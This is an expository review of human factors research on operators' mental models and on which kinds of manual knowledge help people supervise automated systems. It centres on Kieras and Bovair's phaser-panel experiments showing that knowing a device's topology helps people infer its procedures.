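# What operators know about automated systems, and which documentation helps them supervise

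## Mental models and the kinds of knowledge an operator can be given

People who run an automated system, such as a chemical plant, an airliner on autopilot or a car that steers itself, act on some idea of what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this idea a mental model. Operators build theirs from manuals, training, displays and experience on the job. Whoever writes the manual has to decide whether to explain what is inside the machine, the physics behind it, only which buttons to press, or the conditions under which the machine tends to go wrong. Psychologists and engineers have been comparing these options since around 1960, and companies that document AI models for the people who supervise them now face the same choice.

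### What a mental model is

Researchers used the term "mental model" for a long time before they agreed on a meaning. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) found that the literature often used the term but rarely defined it explicitly, and they worried that it was becoming another word for knowledge. If so, the research could show only that people need to know something to do their jobs.

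Rouse and Morris proposed a working definition of a mental model as the mechanism by which a person describes a system's purpose (why it exists) and form (what it looks like), explains its function (how it operates) and state (what it is doing at the moment), and predicts its future states. Someone with a usable model of a central-heating system can say that it exists to keep the house warm and consists of a boiler, pipes and radiators, explain why the boiler has just cut out, and predict whether the bedroom will be warm in an hour. The definition covers both remembered facts and conclusions that the person works out, and Rouse and Morris admitted that it does not fully separate mental models from knowledge in general. Product designers use a looser version today. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a chapter of guidance on AI products, defines the term as a person's understanding of how something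 works and how their own actions affect it.

A mental model can be wrong and still work well enough for everyday use. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and found two theories of how they work. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off. The furnace runs at a constant speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer, not hotter. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting produces more heat per minute. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right, yet Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans hold the valve theory.

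One of them, a well-educated man whom Kempton calls Bill, would turn the dial up high to warm the house quickly, although this saves no time with an ordinary thermostat. Bill correctly understood the general principle that a steady temperature requires the heat coming in to equal the heat leaking out, but he was wrong about one component, the thermostat. His case is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of knowledge when asking what helps. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a British follow-up, also found distinct and inaccurate models of home heating, although its interviewees' ideas about thermostats did not fit neatly into the theories that earlier researchers had described.

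### Why mental models are hard to measure

Bill's case shows that behaviour can be a poor guide to a person's mental model. He believed that a high setting heats the house faster, but he also thought it sinful to use one, so he sometimes set a moderate temperature and waited, as a believer in the feedback theory would. Kempton had automatic records of the thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey houses. In one house the setting changed around waking, mealtimes and bedtime, and in another it changed at least hourly whenever someone was awake. He attributed the frequent changes to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed those families and conceded that a couple who disagreed about the temperature could produce the same pattern.

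Asking people directly about their mental models also has problems. Rouse and Morris cite studies of process control in which operators' actions differed from what they had said they would do. Air traffic controllers had trouble putting their "picture" of the traffic into words. Researchers often have people think aloud while they work, but Rouse and Morris argue that the transcripts show what a person is thinking about and very little about how they think. Someone who reasons in images may distort them when putting them into words, and an expert may say what the questioner seems to want to hear.

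A third approach is to vary the training and infer the mental model from later performance. Bennett (1985), in *Design of Graphic Displays in Computerized Systems*, had students search a database of sounds that differed in pitch and loudness. Some trained on a display with one box for every sound, others on a display with separate rows of boxes for pitch and loudness. All then switched to the same plain-text display. In the last five trials of a session, students who had trained with one box per sound took about 89 seconds to identify a sound, against 104 seconds for the others. Bennett suggested that the students were still reasoning with the picture they had trained on. That may well be right, but one display could have produced much the same difference just by teaching a better habit of searching.

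Models also change, and one person can hold several. Students who have taken college physics often keep their older, pre-Newtonian ideas about motion alongside the correct ones. Rouse and Morris argued that questioning people about a model alters it, and offered a comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as a conjecture. They advised researchers to stop looking for the "true" model and ask whether research on the subject improves design and instruction. This is good advice, because researchers can determine which manual to write by varying what people learn about a machine and counting their errors, even if they never find out what models the readers held. Researchers are still discussing methods, as the subtitle of a September 2026 workshop, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), indicates.

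### What supervision adds

A supervisor watches an automated system, judges its actions and intervenes when needed. Intervening well usually depends on diagnosing which fault explains what the panel shows. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes this job harder for the people who remain.

She argues that a designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, and with checking that the automation works. The designer did not choose these tasks to suit people's abilities.

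Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants require operators to keep a log, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault, so that nothing unusual shows on the panel until the controller can no longer compensate.

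If a company installed a computer because it can weigh more variables than a person, and do so faster, the person supervising it cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

Physical skill deteriorates without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again when they have to take over the controls. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often and because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge expected operators who learned theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it. Operators who take over also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor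 who has to act on a sudden alarm doesn't have time to do so.

Procedures cannot cover every event. Employers train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to use their own judgment where the instructions fall short. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to training, procedures and design in general. It argues that the human factors profession treats variation in what people do as a liability, although few of the profession's remedies would work without it. Simulators help operators prepare for known faults, but Bainbridge recommended training in general strategies for unknown ones. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

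Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" reports no experiment of its own, and it explains why supervisors need knowledge better than it explains which knowledge they need. It does specify that supervisors must remember what they learn through long periods without using it, and be able to apply it to faults that nobody listed.

### The kinds of knowledge

A central-heating system offers an everyday example of each kind of knowledge that a manual can contain.

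| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall function | What the whole system does and is for | It keeps the house at the temperature on the dial |
| Structural knowledge | The parts inside and how they connect | A boiler heats water, and a pump pushes the water through radiators |
| Topology | The specific pattern of connections between parts, controls and indicators | The thermostat in the hall switches the boiler that serves every room |
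| Principles | The general laws or theory on which the system works | A house loses heat faster when the air outside is colder |
| Procedure | A fixed sequence of steps for reaching a goal | Turn the dial to zero, wait a minute, hold down the reset button |
| Usage description | What the system offers and how to use it, without how it works | The dial sets the temperature and the timer sets the hours |
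| Behaviour description | When the system succeeds or fails, with rates where known | The bedrooms stay cold whenever a fire is burning in the hall |

Suppose the bedrooms are cold one evening while the hall is warm. A householder who knows the topology can work out that the fire in the hall warmed the thermostat, which switched off the boiler and let every radiator cool. Someone with the behaviour description can find the answer without any theory, provided that the writer of the manual foresaw fires. Principles explain why the bedrooms lose heat but not why the boiler stopped. The reset procedure does not help, because the boiler is working properly.

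Smith and Collins (1983), in *Applied Cognitive Science*, summarise work by Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown on what a person needs in order to "run" a system in the mind. The person must know which components connect to which, and how each component's output changes when its input changes. De Kleer and Brown warned that the description of a component should not refer to what the whole system does. A householder who has learned that the thermostat is "the part that keeps the house warm" can't use that description to work out what happens when the thermostat sticks. If the description is "it closes a switch when the air around it is colder than the setting", the householder can replace it with "the switch stays closed" and work out that the boiler never stops and the house overheats. Smith and Collins note that people find it very difficult to keep the function of the whole system out of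 their descriptions of components.

Working operators also seem to learn about failures on their own. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators by Gary Klein, Ron Besuijen and a colleague. The researchers first defined a mental model as someone's understanding of how a thing works. After the study, they added how it fails, the workarounds, and the confusions. The study was small, but a manual that covers only normal operation would leave out three of the four parts of this definition.

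Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, arranged knowledge of a system by how abstract it is. In Rouse and Morris's summary his scheme has five levels, which look like this for the heating:

1. Physical form: a white box on the kitchen wall, copper pipes, a dial in the hall.
2. Physical function: gas burns in the boiler, and an electric motor turns the pump.
3. Functional structure: a heat source, a circulation loop and a feedback control, whether the fuel is gas or electricity.
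4. Abstract function: the balance between the energy that enters the house and the energy that escapes.
5. Functional meaning or purpose: a comfortable house at a bearable cost.

All five descriptions are correct, but they answer different questions. Rasmussen was interested in how people move between them. A system's purpose explains why it should work in a particular way, while the causes of a fault lie in its physical parts. A householder has to know what the heating is for to recognise that a bedroom at twelve degrees is a fault, and has to look at the thermostat and the fire to find out what went wrong. A supervisor who diagnoses faults therefore probably needs some knowledge of both the system's purpose and its physical parts.

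The word "functional" has conflicting meanings in this literature. At the top of Rasmussen's scheme, it refers to a system's purpose. In the middle, it refers to higher-order relations between variables, such as how the heat delivered depends on the flow and temperature of the water, regardless of the hardware. Rouse and Morris use "function" to mean how a system operates. Smith and Collins describe an experiment on assembling an electrical circuit in which the "function" material explained how electricity flows through the conductors. *User Modelling*, teaching notes on human-computer interaction, uses "functional model" for knowing how to use a device and "structural model" for knowing how it works. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), an experiment with an AI writing assistant, divides its instructional videos in a similar way, and only the "structural" video covers the internal mechanisms.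 An explanation of how current flows through a circuit is therefore functional in the assembly experiment but would be structural in the writing experiment. When a study reports that "functional" knowledge helped, readers need to check what the participants were given. Using "overall function" for what a system does and is for, and "usage description" for how to use it, avoids this ambiguity.

### Whether knowing how it works should help

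In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) start from the strong but opposing intuitions that a person who knows how a device works inside must be better at operating it and that such knowledge is unlikely to be of any use. They narrowed "mental model" to this knowledge of internal mechanisms, which they called a device model. Their definition is much narrower than Rouse and Morris's.

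The telephone is Kieras and Bovair's best example of a device people can use without a device model, meaning knowledge of how it works. The telephone system is extremely complex, and very few people understand it, even among the highly educated. Yet almost everybody can make a call, and can dial overseas with minimal instruction. Some large makers of word processors had also concluded that users didn't need a device model, and left explanations of how the machine worked out of their instructional material. Many customers still learned to use the machines in a reasonable time, but Kieras and Bovair noticed that many of these customers' errors seemed to come from not knowing how the system worked. People also infer a device model when they aren't given one, and a badly inaccurate model could be expected to hurt their performance.

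The telephone example is weaker evidence about supervising a system than about operating one. A caller who cannot get through tries again or reports the fault, and the telephone company employs other people to diagnose the exchange. Bainbridge's operator has a job like theirs. Even for people in that job, the case for explaining how the system works is not obvious, since Rouse and Morris found little evidence that training in theory improves performance.

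Kieras and Bovair hypothesized that a device model helps only if the operator can infer the operating procedures from it. On this view, an explanation's relevance to the task matters far more than its depth, and even a superficial account of the parts is enough if the operator can work out the right steps from it.

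## Experiments on learning to operate a simple device

Kieras and Bovair tested their hypothesis on a small control panel that nobody had used before, run from a laboratory computer. Only some participants studied a diagram of its insides before using it. In Experiment 1 everyone then learned the same operating procedures, while in Experiments 2 and 3 they had to work the procedures out for themselves. People who knew how the machine worked did better in all three experiments, and Experiment 3 suggests that they mainly needed to know its topology, or which parts connect to which.

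### The panel and the diagram

The panel has a power switch, a rotary selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The selector can point to "MA", "SA" or "N". The goal is always to make one particular light flash. When everything works, the operator turns on the power, sets the selector to MA or SA, presses the button for that setting and waits for the flashing to stop. The operator then returns the selector to N and turns off the power.

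In Experiment 1, half of the participants (the model group) learned what the letters stand for. They read that the panel controls the phasers, the energy weapons of the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek*, and they studied a block diagram of the system. Power flows from the ship through an energy booster to a main accumulator (MA) and a secondary accumulator (SA), which store it. The selector determines which accumulator can discharge into the phaser bank; in neutral (N), neither can. Each accumulator has its own firing button.

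One light comes on when the system is drawing power from the ship. The booster and the main accumulator each have a light that comes on only if the part is working and receiving power. A fourth light flashes when the phasers fire. The secondary accumulator has no light, so the operator can only find out whether it works by trying to fire from it.

Kieras and Bovair gave half the participants a shallow account of the device. These participants learned what each part passes on and where it goes, but not how an accumulator stores power or what happens inside the booster. The other half, the rote group, learned only the steps and the goal of making the light flash.

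Operators had to learn ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. In two of the malfunctions, one accumulator had failed, but the operator could still fire from the other. In the remaining six, nothing would make the light flash, so the operator had to type "E" for error and switch the system off.

Kieras and Bovair deliberately included unnecessary steps in four of the malfunction procedures. When the booster fails, for example, its light stays off from the moment the power comes on, and no power can reach the parts beyond the booster. An operator following the procedure still sets the selector and presses the firing button before reporting the error. An operator who knows what the light means can skip those steps.

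### Learning the procedures

Forty people recruited on a university campus completed the first session of Experiment 1, 20 in each group. The model group had to answer 12 multiple-choice questions about the system before starting on the procedures. One correct answer, for example, was that pressing the secondary firing button does nothing while the selector points to the main accumulator. Anyone who made a mistake read the material again and retook the quiz.

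Both groups then received the same procedure training. The computer prompted them for each step and corrected their mistakes. They then had to carry out the procedure from memory three times in a row without an error. The model group had the diagram on the wall during this training, but not during the tests that followed.

The model group took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, and the rote group took 270.

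| Procedure | Accumulator requested | What has failed | Can it still fire? | Model group (seconds) | Rote group (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main | Nothing | Yes | 260 | 427 |
| 2 | Secondary | Nothing | Yes | 138 | 172 |
| 3 | Main | Booster | No | 206 | 197 |
| 4 | Main | Phaser bank | No | 374 | 347 |
| 5 | Main | Main accumulator | Yes, from the secondary | 183 | 390 |
| 6 | Main | Both accumulators | No | 165 | 234 |
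| 7 | Secondary | Booster | No | 194 | 173 |
| 8 | Secondary | Both accumulators | No | 121 | 169 |
| 9 | Secondary | Secondary accumulator | Yes, from the main | 137 | 380 |
| 10 | Secondary | Secondary accumulator and phaser bank | No | 159 | 207 |

Procedures 1, 5 and 9 account for 617 of the 759 seconds that the model group saved, and they are the only ones with a statistically significant difference between the groups. Procedure 1 was everyone's first attempt at operating the panel. In Procedures 5 and 9, one accumulator has failed and the operator switches to the other, which is an obvious thing to try for someone who has seen the diagram. While learning Procedure 9, the model group made an average of 0.06 mistakes and the rote group 2.59. The model group was slightly slower on three of the other procedures.

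A person learning by rote has to memorise the switch to the other accumulator as a new series of steps. *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions* (Kieras, 1985) describes a later experiment in which people learned procedures for the same panel entirely by rote. Kieras wrote each procedure as a set of if-then rules and counted how many were new to the learner at that point. This count alone explained 69% of the variation in training time. If rote learners need more training time for each new rule, it makes sense that the diagram saved the most time where a procedure departed from what people already knew.

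### What people remembered

Participants took two tests straight after training and a third about a week later, with 16 trials in each. Half of the trials involved a malfunction, and nobody received feedback. Across the three tests, the model group used a correct procedure in 80% of trials and the rote group in 67%.

The gap was widest on the second test, when Kieras and Bovair asked people to shorten the procedures where they could. The model group's accuracy barely changed, while the rote group's fell from 70% to about 60%. People who had memorised the steps apparently could not tell which ones were safe to leave out.

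A week later, the 37 people who came back were correct in 79% of trials in the model group and 71% in the rote group. The model group took a shortcut in 48% of the cases that allowed one, and the rote group in 16%. When the booster had failed and the operator had been asked to fire from the main accumulator, the two groups were almost equally likely to reach the correct result (78% and 74%), but 72% of the model group took the shortcut, against 32% of the rote group. In this case, knowing how the device worked mostly made people more efficient. It made a larger difference to accuracy when the secondary accumulator had failed, where everyone in the model group was correct but only 63% of the rote group were. The model group also carried out the taught procedures faster, averaging 16.8 seconds against 20.1 over the three tests.

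The one-week result supports the theory less than it appears to. Kieras and Bovair argued that knowing how a device works should help after a long break, because a person who has forgotten a step can work it out again. The model group's advantage should therefore grow as memories fade, but it shrank from 12 percentage points right after training to 8 a week later, because the rote group had not become less accurate. A week may be too short to test this, since everyone had practiced each procedure until they had done it perfectly three times. The supervisors Bainbridge described have to remember what they learned for much longer.

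The model group was also far more likely than the rote group to never press a firing button because they had wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This mistake accounted for 28% of the model group's errors (roughly 49 cases) and 5% of the rote group's (roughly 15 cases), although the rote group made more errors overall. Kieras and Bovair concluded that a device model can impair some aspects of performance. They also took the different pattern of errors as evidence that the model group had not just been more motivated.

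A supervisor who made this mistake would shut down a machine that could still run. Pressing the firing button for the accumulator that the selector was not pointing to was characteristic of the rote group, making up 11% of its errors and 2% of the model group's. The most common error in both groups was trying both accumulators when the lights already showed that the second attempt would fail. This happened mainly with a fault in the phaser bank that few people in either group diagnosed.

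When Kieras and Bovair asked people afterwards to describe the device, most of the rote group recognised the power switch, and many understood the basic relations between the controls. They were much vaguer about what the device was for, and one person suggested a security board. Experiment 1 therefore compares people who were taught a device model with people who had partly made up their own.

### What the explanation cost

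The model group spent an average of 1,141 seconds (about 19 minutes) studying the system and passing the quiz, which shortened their procedure training by about 760 seconds (13 minutes). Their training took about 51 minutes in total, compared with about 45 for the rote group, so the explanation took more time than it saved in training.

Kieras later described the time spent on the model as "roughly the same as the savings". That is generous, because learning the model took 50% more time than it saved. He also pointed out that he and Bovair had not optimised the material. This is fair, because participants spent part of those 19 minutes on the quiz and on rereading, and they kept getting stuck on the same few questions about the selector and what the booster and accumulator lights mean.

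The explanation saved an average of 76 seconds per procedure, so it would make up for the time spent on it after about 15 procedures. This estimate is rough because nearly all of the saving came from three of the ten procedures. An explanation would make up for its time sooner in a manual for a machine with many unfamiliar fault procedures, and might never do so if the machine's procedures all look alike.

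The model group spent six minutes longer studying and practising than the rote group spent practising, and it had better retention and used more shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair stopped training on each procedure after three correct runs, and they had no group that practised for as long as the model group's total training time. Some of the model group's advantage on the tests could therefore be due to the additional time.

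### Working the procedures out

If knowing how the device works helps people because they can infer the procedures from it, they should be able to operate it without being taught the procedures. In Experiment 2, Kieras and Bovair asked ten students, five in each group, to work out how to make the light flash while thinking aloud. The researchers removed hints about the order of the steps from the model group's material and no longer told either group which position of the power switch was "on".

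All five people in the model group began with the main accumulator. They found the procedure in an average of 7.4 actions, and the minimum was seven. One of them went over the minimum because he tried to fire before turning on the power. He said he wanted to see whether the accumulators still held a charge. The attempt failed, but it was a reasonable test because he had just read that accumulators store power.

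Four of the five people in the rote group discovered the secondary accumulator's procedure first. They took an average of 26 actions, though five would have been enough. The fifth person found the main accumulator's procedure after 14 actions. Once they had a working procedure, the rote group soon shortened it to the steps the model group used.

The researchers then introduced the eight malfunctions, mixed with an equal number of normal trials, and took people through the whole set two or three times.

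| Run through the malfunctions | Model group (mean actions) | Rote group (mean actions) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.2 | 23.1 |
| Second | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| Third | | 8.2 |

Over the first two runs, the model group averaged 8.8 actions per malfunction and the rote group 16.9. The difference had disappeared by the rote group's third run. Trial and error is a workable way to learn a panel this small, as long as errors do no harm. Action counts are an incomplete measure of skill, though. The researchers stopped once a person was handling every situation correctly and without much hesitation, but three of the five people in the rote group ran out of time before reaching that point.

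In the first run, 85% of the model group's button presses made sense given how the machine works, compared with 43% of the rote group's. The other presses included trying to fire with the power off, pressing both buttons at once, and pressing the button for the wrong accumulator. When explaining their actions, the model group talked about whether power was reaching a part, while the rote group talked about how they were searching, for instance from left to right.

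Everyone in the rote group complained at some point that the device was unreliable, and three suspected the experimenter of tricking them. Some thought it might work on every other trial. Two people in the model group also called it unreliable, but none of them suspected a trick. Kieras speculated that much of what people call computer anxiety could come from being unable to explain or predict what a system is doing. Five people are not enough to establish that, but the idea matters for diagnosis, because an operator who thinks a machine behaves at random has little reason to look for a cause.

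Some details of the setup probably enlarged the difference. The researchers told the rote group that they expected trial and error, which may have encouraged more of it. The model group had the diagram above the panel the whole time, so the experiment tested whether people can use a diagram in front of them as much as whether they can reason from memory. The result is still useful evidence for someone deciding whether to print a diagram on the machine.

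### Separating the connections from the story

The material that the model group studied in Experiments 1 and 2 gave people a story they may have enjoyed, and explained what the machine was for, why it needs a booster and two accumulators, and which control affects which part. Any of these could have helped. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) reports in full a third experiment designed to separate their effects.

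Kieras tested 39 students and analysed the results of 30. Each student tried to operate the panel once in each of the ten situations, without training in the procedures. He independently varied whether students received the *Star Trek* story and whether they received specific information about the controls, which produced four groups.

Ten people received both. Their material was much the same as the model group's in the earlier experiments, except that it now specified that only the four internal components could fail. Kieras told this to everyone who received the control information because people in both groups in Experiment 2 had blamed failures on broken wires, lights or buttons.

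Another ten received the control information without the story. They studied the same diagram with different labels. The booster was called a "buffer", the accumulators "activators", and the phaser bank a "pulser". The text explained how power flows between these parts and which controls and lights belong to them, but not what any of the parts do or why the machine has them.

Five people received the story without the control information. They learned why the Federation's starships need phasers, and read a page of invented physics in which matter and antimatter release energy, "energon rings" store it, and a zirconium cylinder turns it into a beam. Kieras made this text about as long as the others and gave it its own diagram and a quiz that everyone had to pass. The text did not mention any of the panel's switches, buttons or lights. The last five people, like the earlier rote groups, received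 neither the story nor the control information.

| Mean actions per situation | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Without control information | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| With control information | 6.3 | 6.3 |

People with the control information needed 6.3 actions on average, compared with 21.0 for people without it. The story had no statistically significant effect, alone or combined with the control information.

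In the comparison between the two groups of ten, people who knew the machine's topology gained nothing measurable from also knowing its overall function or the reasons for its parts. Those who operated the "pulser" knew only that they had to make a light flash. They needed no more actions than those who knew that they were firing phasers, what the booster was boosting, and why there were two accumulators.

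The group given the invented physics tests whether knowing a system's principles helps people operate it. These five people knew what the system did and had passed a quiz on the theory behind it, but they needed nearly three times as many actions as the people given the topology. This is because a person can understand how an energon ring collapses without knowing which button goes with which selector setting.

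This is good evidence that topology helps a great deal, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. The people who had only the story averaged 17.7 actions, about a quarter fewer than the 24.3 of those who had nothing. With five people in each group, that difference could easily be chance, but it could also be real. Kieras wrote in 1985 that the story and principles "provided no facilitation at all", but the groups were too small to show that. He also discarded the results of nine participants, some because they had not understood the instructions. If more of these came from one group than from another, the averages could be misleading.

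The material on the controls also included principles. Kieras describes the critical information as the topology "together with the principle of power flow", meaning that power travels along the connections and that a broken part blocks it. Someone who didn't know this could not have used the diagram, but most adults already know it from household electricity, so it took little teaching. The experiment shows that a theory remote from the controls did not help much. It does not show how useful a theory directly related to them would be. On this panel, power either reaches a part or does not, but an operator managing a temperature or pressure that rises gradually may need to know kinds of laws that had no use here.

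Similarly, all of the participants knew the goal. The results suggest only that a flashing light was enough of a goal for this task, not that an operator doesn't need to know what a machine is supposed to achieve.

### When to explain how a machine works

Kieras interpreted the three experiments as confirming the original hypothesis about inferring procedures. He added a second condition for explaining a machine's workings in a manual: the user must benefit from inferring the procedures instead of learning them by rote. He considered any technical detail beyond this a waste of the reader's time.

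Word processors of the period illustrate both conditions. A designer chose "EUN" arbitrarily as the key sequence that exits the program, so a user could not work it out from an explanation of computing. Nobody needs an explanation of why the up-arrow key moves the cursor up. Between these cases, users should perhaps know some facts about how the program works, but Kieras had no method for identifying those facts in advance.

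Kieras thought the same reasoning applied to people who repair electronics. Technicians often fix complex equipment by finding the faulty module and replacing it. To find it, they trace power or signals from one module to the next, which requires knowing how the modules in that particular system are connected. Ohm's law and the physics of transistors become important only when a technician has to find a fault among the individual components of a circuit. Kieras cites a report by Nicholas Bond and Douglas Towne in which standard training in electronics theory was commonly of little or no value for troubleshooting. This fits the results from the panel, although Kieras had not tested technicians on it.

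By Kieras's account, other researchers who tried to show that explanations help people learn text editors almost uniformly failed. He suspected that their explanations were not specific enough. In 1983, his own group found that a device model had weak and inconsistent effects, and clearly none in some tasks. Kieras went back over the material and found that people could infer only some of the procedures from it. This diagnosis is plausible, but he made it after seeing the results. A fair test of the theory would require someone to predict from the text of a manual which procedures it will help with, and then run the experiment.

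More explanation may even do harm. Kieras and Bovair warned that people can misremember or misunderstand a device model, and that a sufficiently complicated one might not be worth the effort of learning. Duff and Barnard (1990) later tested a counter-intuitive prediction of this kind in *Influencing behaviour via device representation: Decreasing performance by increasing instruction*.

### How far the results apply to supervision

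Participants in these experiments did not supervise an automated system. The panel responded immediately when they touched it and otherwise did nothing. Participants expected malfunctions, which occurred in half of the trials in Experiments 1 and 2, and they began every trial from the same known state. They never had to notice that a machine had started to go wrong after running well for hours. They worked for a session or two with a fixed device of four parts, each of which either worked or did not.

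The experiments resemble a supervisor's job more closely when they test unfamiliar faults. In Experiments 2 and 3, people faced malfunctions they had not been taught a procedure for, and those who knew the topology handled them in far fewer actions from the beginning. Bainbridge expected operators to need more than procedures in this situation. However, this evidence comes from only 40 people, 20 of them in groups of five.

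The rote group in Experiment 2 caught up within three runs, so it is also unclear how much of the advantage would remain among experienced operators. People's ways of finding faults change with practice even on a very simple machine. *Modeling how, when, and what is learned in a simple fault-finding task* describes a computer model that learns as it finds faults on a simple control panel. The model reproduced people's average fault-finding times and the relative difficulty of the faults.

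Experienced people can run into trouble because they skip instructions. In a separate study, Kieras gave electronics experts and non-experts a range of devices, from a portable radio to a laboratory stimulator that was unfamiliar even to the experts. Some people received step-by-step instructions, and others had a menu that let them choose how much detail to read. Those with the menu operated the radio in less than half the time taken by those with step-by-step instructions. On unfamiliar devices, however, they could take 39% to 71% longer, because they tried to get by with hardly any instructions. Many of the experts read only the statement of the task, plugged a lamp into the wrong socket of the stimulator and then spent a long time trying to make it work.

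Kieras recommended that people who have to operate one machine under stress drill the specific procedures until they become automatic. He thought it more productive to teach people who maintain many kinds of equipment the general constraints that a machine has to satisfy to work. A supervisor who watches a single system for months and then has to deal with an unforeseen fault does not fit neatly into either group.

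## How people work out a procedure from knowledge of the parts

In their hypothesis about inferring procedures, Kieras and Bovair assumed that the operator already knows the goal and the basic actions, such as turning a switch. They predicted that an explanation would be useless to operators who have practised a procedure thoroughly or can see it from the controls, because these operators have nothing to infer. They expected an explanation to help when someone faces an unfamiliar device, looks for a fault, keeps a machine running despite a fault, pursues a new goal, wants a quicker method, or has forgotten the steps. Supervisors who have to intervene are often in one of these situations.

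Kieras and Bovair caution that experts' understanding of a machine may not be what produced their procedures for it, even though experts usually have both the understanding and a full set of procedures. They may rely on practised procedures almost all the time, and think about the insides of the machine only when they have no procedure that works. Researchers cannot easily determine this by watching experts. Deriving the procedures from the diagram, one inference at a time, at least shows whether the diagram contains enough information to produce them.

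### Three faults on the phaser panel

The diagram of the phaser panel comes down to a single logical condition. Let P mean that the power switch is on. Let B, M, S and K mean that the booster, the main accumulator, the secondary accumulator and the phaser bank are in working order. Let m mean that the selector points to MA while the operator presses the main firing button, and let s mean the same for SA and the secondary button. The light flashes exactly when this is true:

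> P AND B AND K AND ((M AND m) OR (S AND s))

The operator controls P, m and s, but m and s cannot both be true because the selector points to one setting at a time. B, M, S and K depend on the condition of the machine, and two of the panel's lights give information about them. The booster light is on when P AND B is true, and the main accumulator light is on when P AND B AND M is true. This assumes that the switches, lights and wires never fail.

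Suppose the operator has to fire from the main accumulator and turns on the power.

If the booster light stays off, B must be false, because P is true. Every route to the phaser bank runs through the booster, so no setting of the controls can make the condition true. The operator can report the error immediately in four steps (power on, "E" for error, power off, "F" for finished), whereas the procedure that Kieras and Bovair taught takes seven.

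When the booster light is on but the main accumulator light is off, B is true and M is false, which leaves only S AND s. The operator should turn the selector straight to SA and press the secondary button. This takes six steps instead of the eight in the taught procedure. If the light still doesn't flash, either the secondary accumulator or the phaser bank has failed. The operator can't tell which, but doesn't need to, because there is nothing left to try.

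**Both lights are on, but pressing the main firing button produces no flash.** P, B, M and m are all true, so K must be false, which means the phaser bank is not working. The secondary accumulator feeds the same phaser bank, so the operator should report the error without trying it. The taught procedure has seven steps and allows no shortcut, because the only way to test the phaser bank is to fire.

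### A program that reasons from the diagram

In 1984, Kieras wrote a computer program that makes these inferences. Psychologists were writing a great deal about mental models at the time, but very few had specified how a person would use one, and he wanted at least one case worked out in full.

The program stores the diagram in its long-term memory as about 60 short statements, such as "the booster is a component", "the booster light is at the booster" and "the power switch connects to the point before the booster". Another statement gives the goal, to get the phaser light on. None of them explains what a booster boosts or why the machine has two accumulators. A separate working memory holds the program's current goals and its record of how far the power has reached.

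The program also has 59 if-then rules in five groups. The first group identifies the controls, for example by finding the switch nearest the power source. The second traces power forward through the connections, and the third searches backward from the goal for a path. The fourth operates the controls, and the fifth deals with failures.

The main accumulator fault shows how the rules work together. The program first sets the selector to MA and turns on the power. It does not have to infer these steps, because the experimenter has already told the operator which setting to use. It then traces the power:

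1. The booster light is on, so the booster works and power leaves it.
2. Power reaches the main accumulator, but the light there is off, so the program records the main accumulator as bad.

Next, the program works backward from the phaser light. Power must pass through the selector to reach the phaser bank. The MA setting leads to a bad component, so the program records a step to turn the selector to SA. The secondary firing button is one step further back, and the program records a step to press it. The search then passes through the secondary accumulator, which is not known to be bad, and ends at a point that already has power. The recorded steps form the plan. The program turns the selector and presses the button, and the light flashes.

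When a plan fails, the program looks for a component with power going in and none coming out, and records it as bad. If that component is the booster or the phaser bank, the program stops. Otherwise it throws away the whole plan and starts again, even if half of it could be reused. Kieras called this part of the program effective but very crude.

The rules for tracing power do not refer to phasers, so they can run a different machine if someone replaces the list of statements. Kieras occasionally tried this during development with a second, rather different device, and the program could operate it both normally and with various faults, but he did not test this systematically. The approach is also limited to machines in which power is either flowing or not and each part is either working or broken.

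This demonstrates that the connections and a simple rule about flow are enough to work out what to do on this panel. It explains why the *Star Trek* story added nothing measurable for people who already had the control information. But the program also needs some knowledge that is not in the diagram. Kieras gave it rules to operate switches first, then selectors, then buttons, and to prefer whatever is called "main". He assumed that people bring such habits from other equipment.

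Kieras also thought that programs of this kind could help people write manuals. A writer could list the facts in a manual and check whether a set of rules can derive the procedures from them. If not, the manual leaves out something that readers need. Any fact that the derivation never uses could be cut. This would be laborious for a large system, but he thought that a word processor might be easier than it looks, because many of its operations move information from one place to another, much as the panel moves power.

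### Comparing the program's pauses with people's

Kieras used the timing of people's actions to test whether they reason like the program. The order of the actions was not enough evidence, because a program built to follow the diagram will produce the logical sequence however people reason. For each action, he counted the statements the program had added to or removed from its working memory since the previous action. If people reason similarly, they should pause longer before actions with higher counts.

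The program predicts that the operator will set the power switch and the selector quickly, then pause for a long time before pressing the first firing button. If the light flashes, the operator should report success quickly. If it does not, the operator should take another long pause to make a new plan, then carry out its steps quickly. The operator should also pause for a long time before reporting that the machine cannot work.

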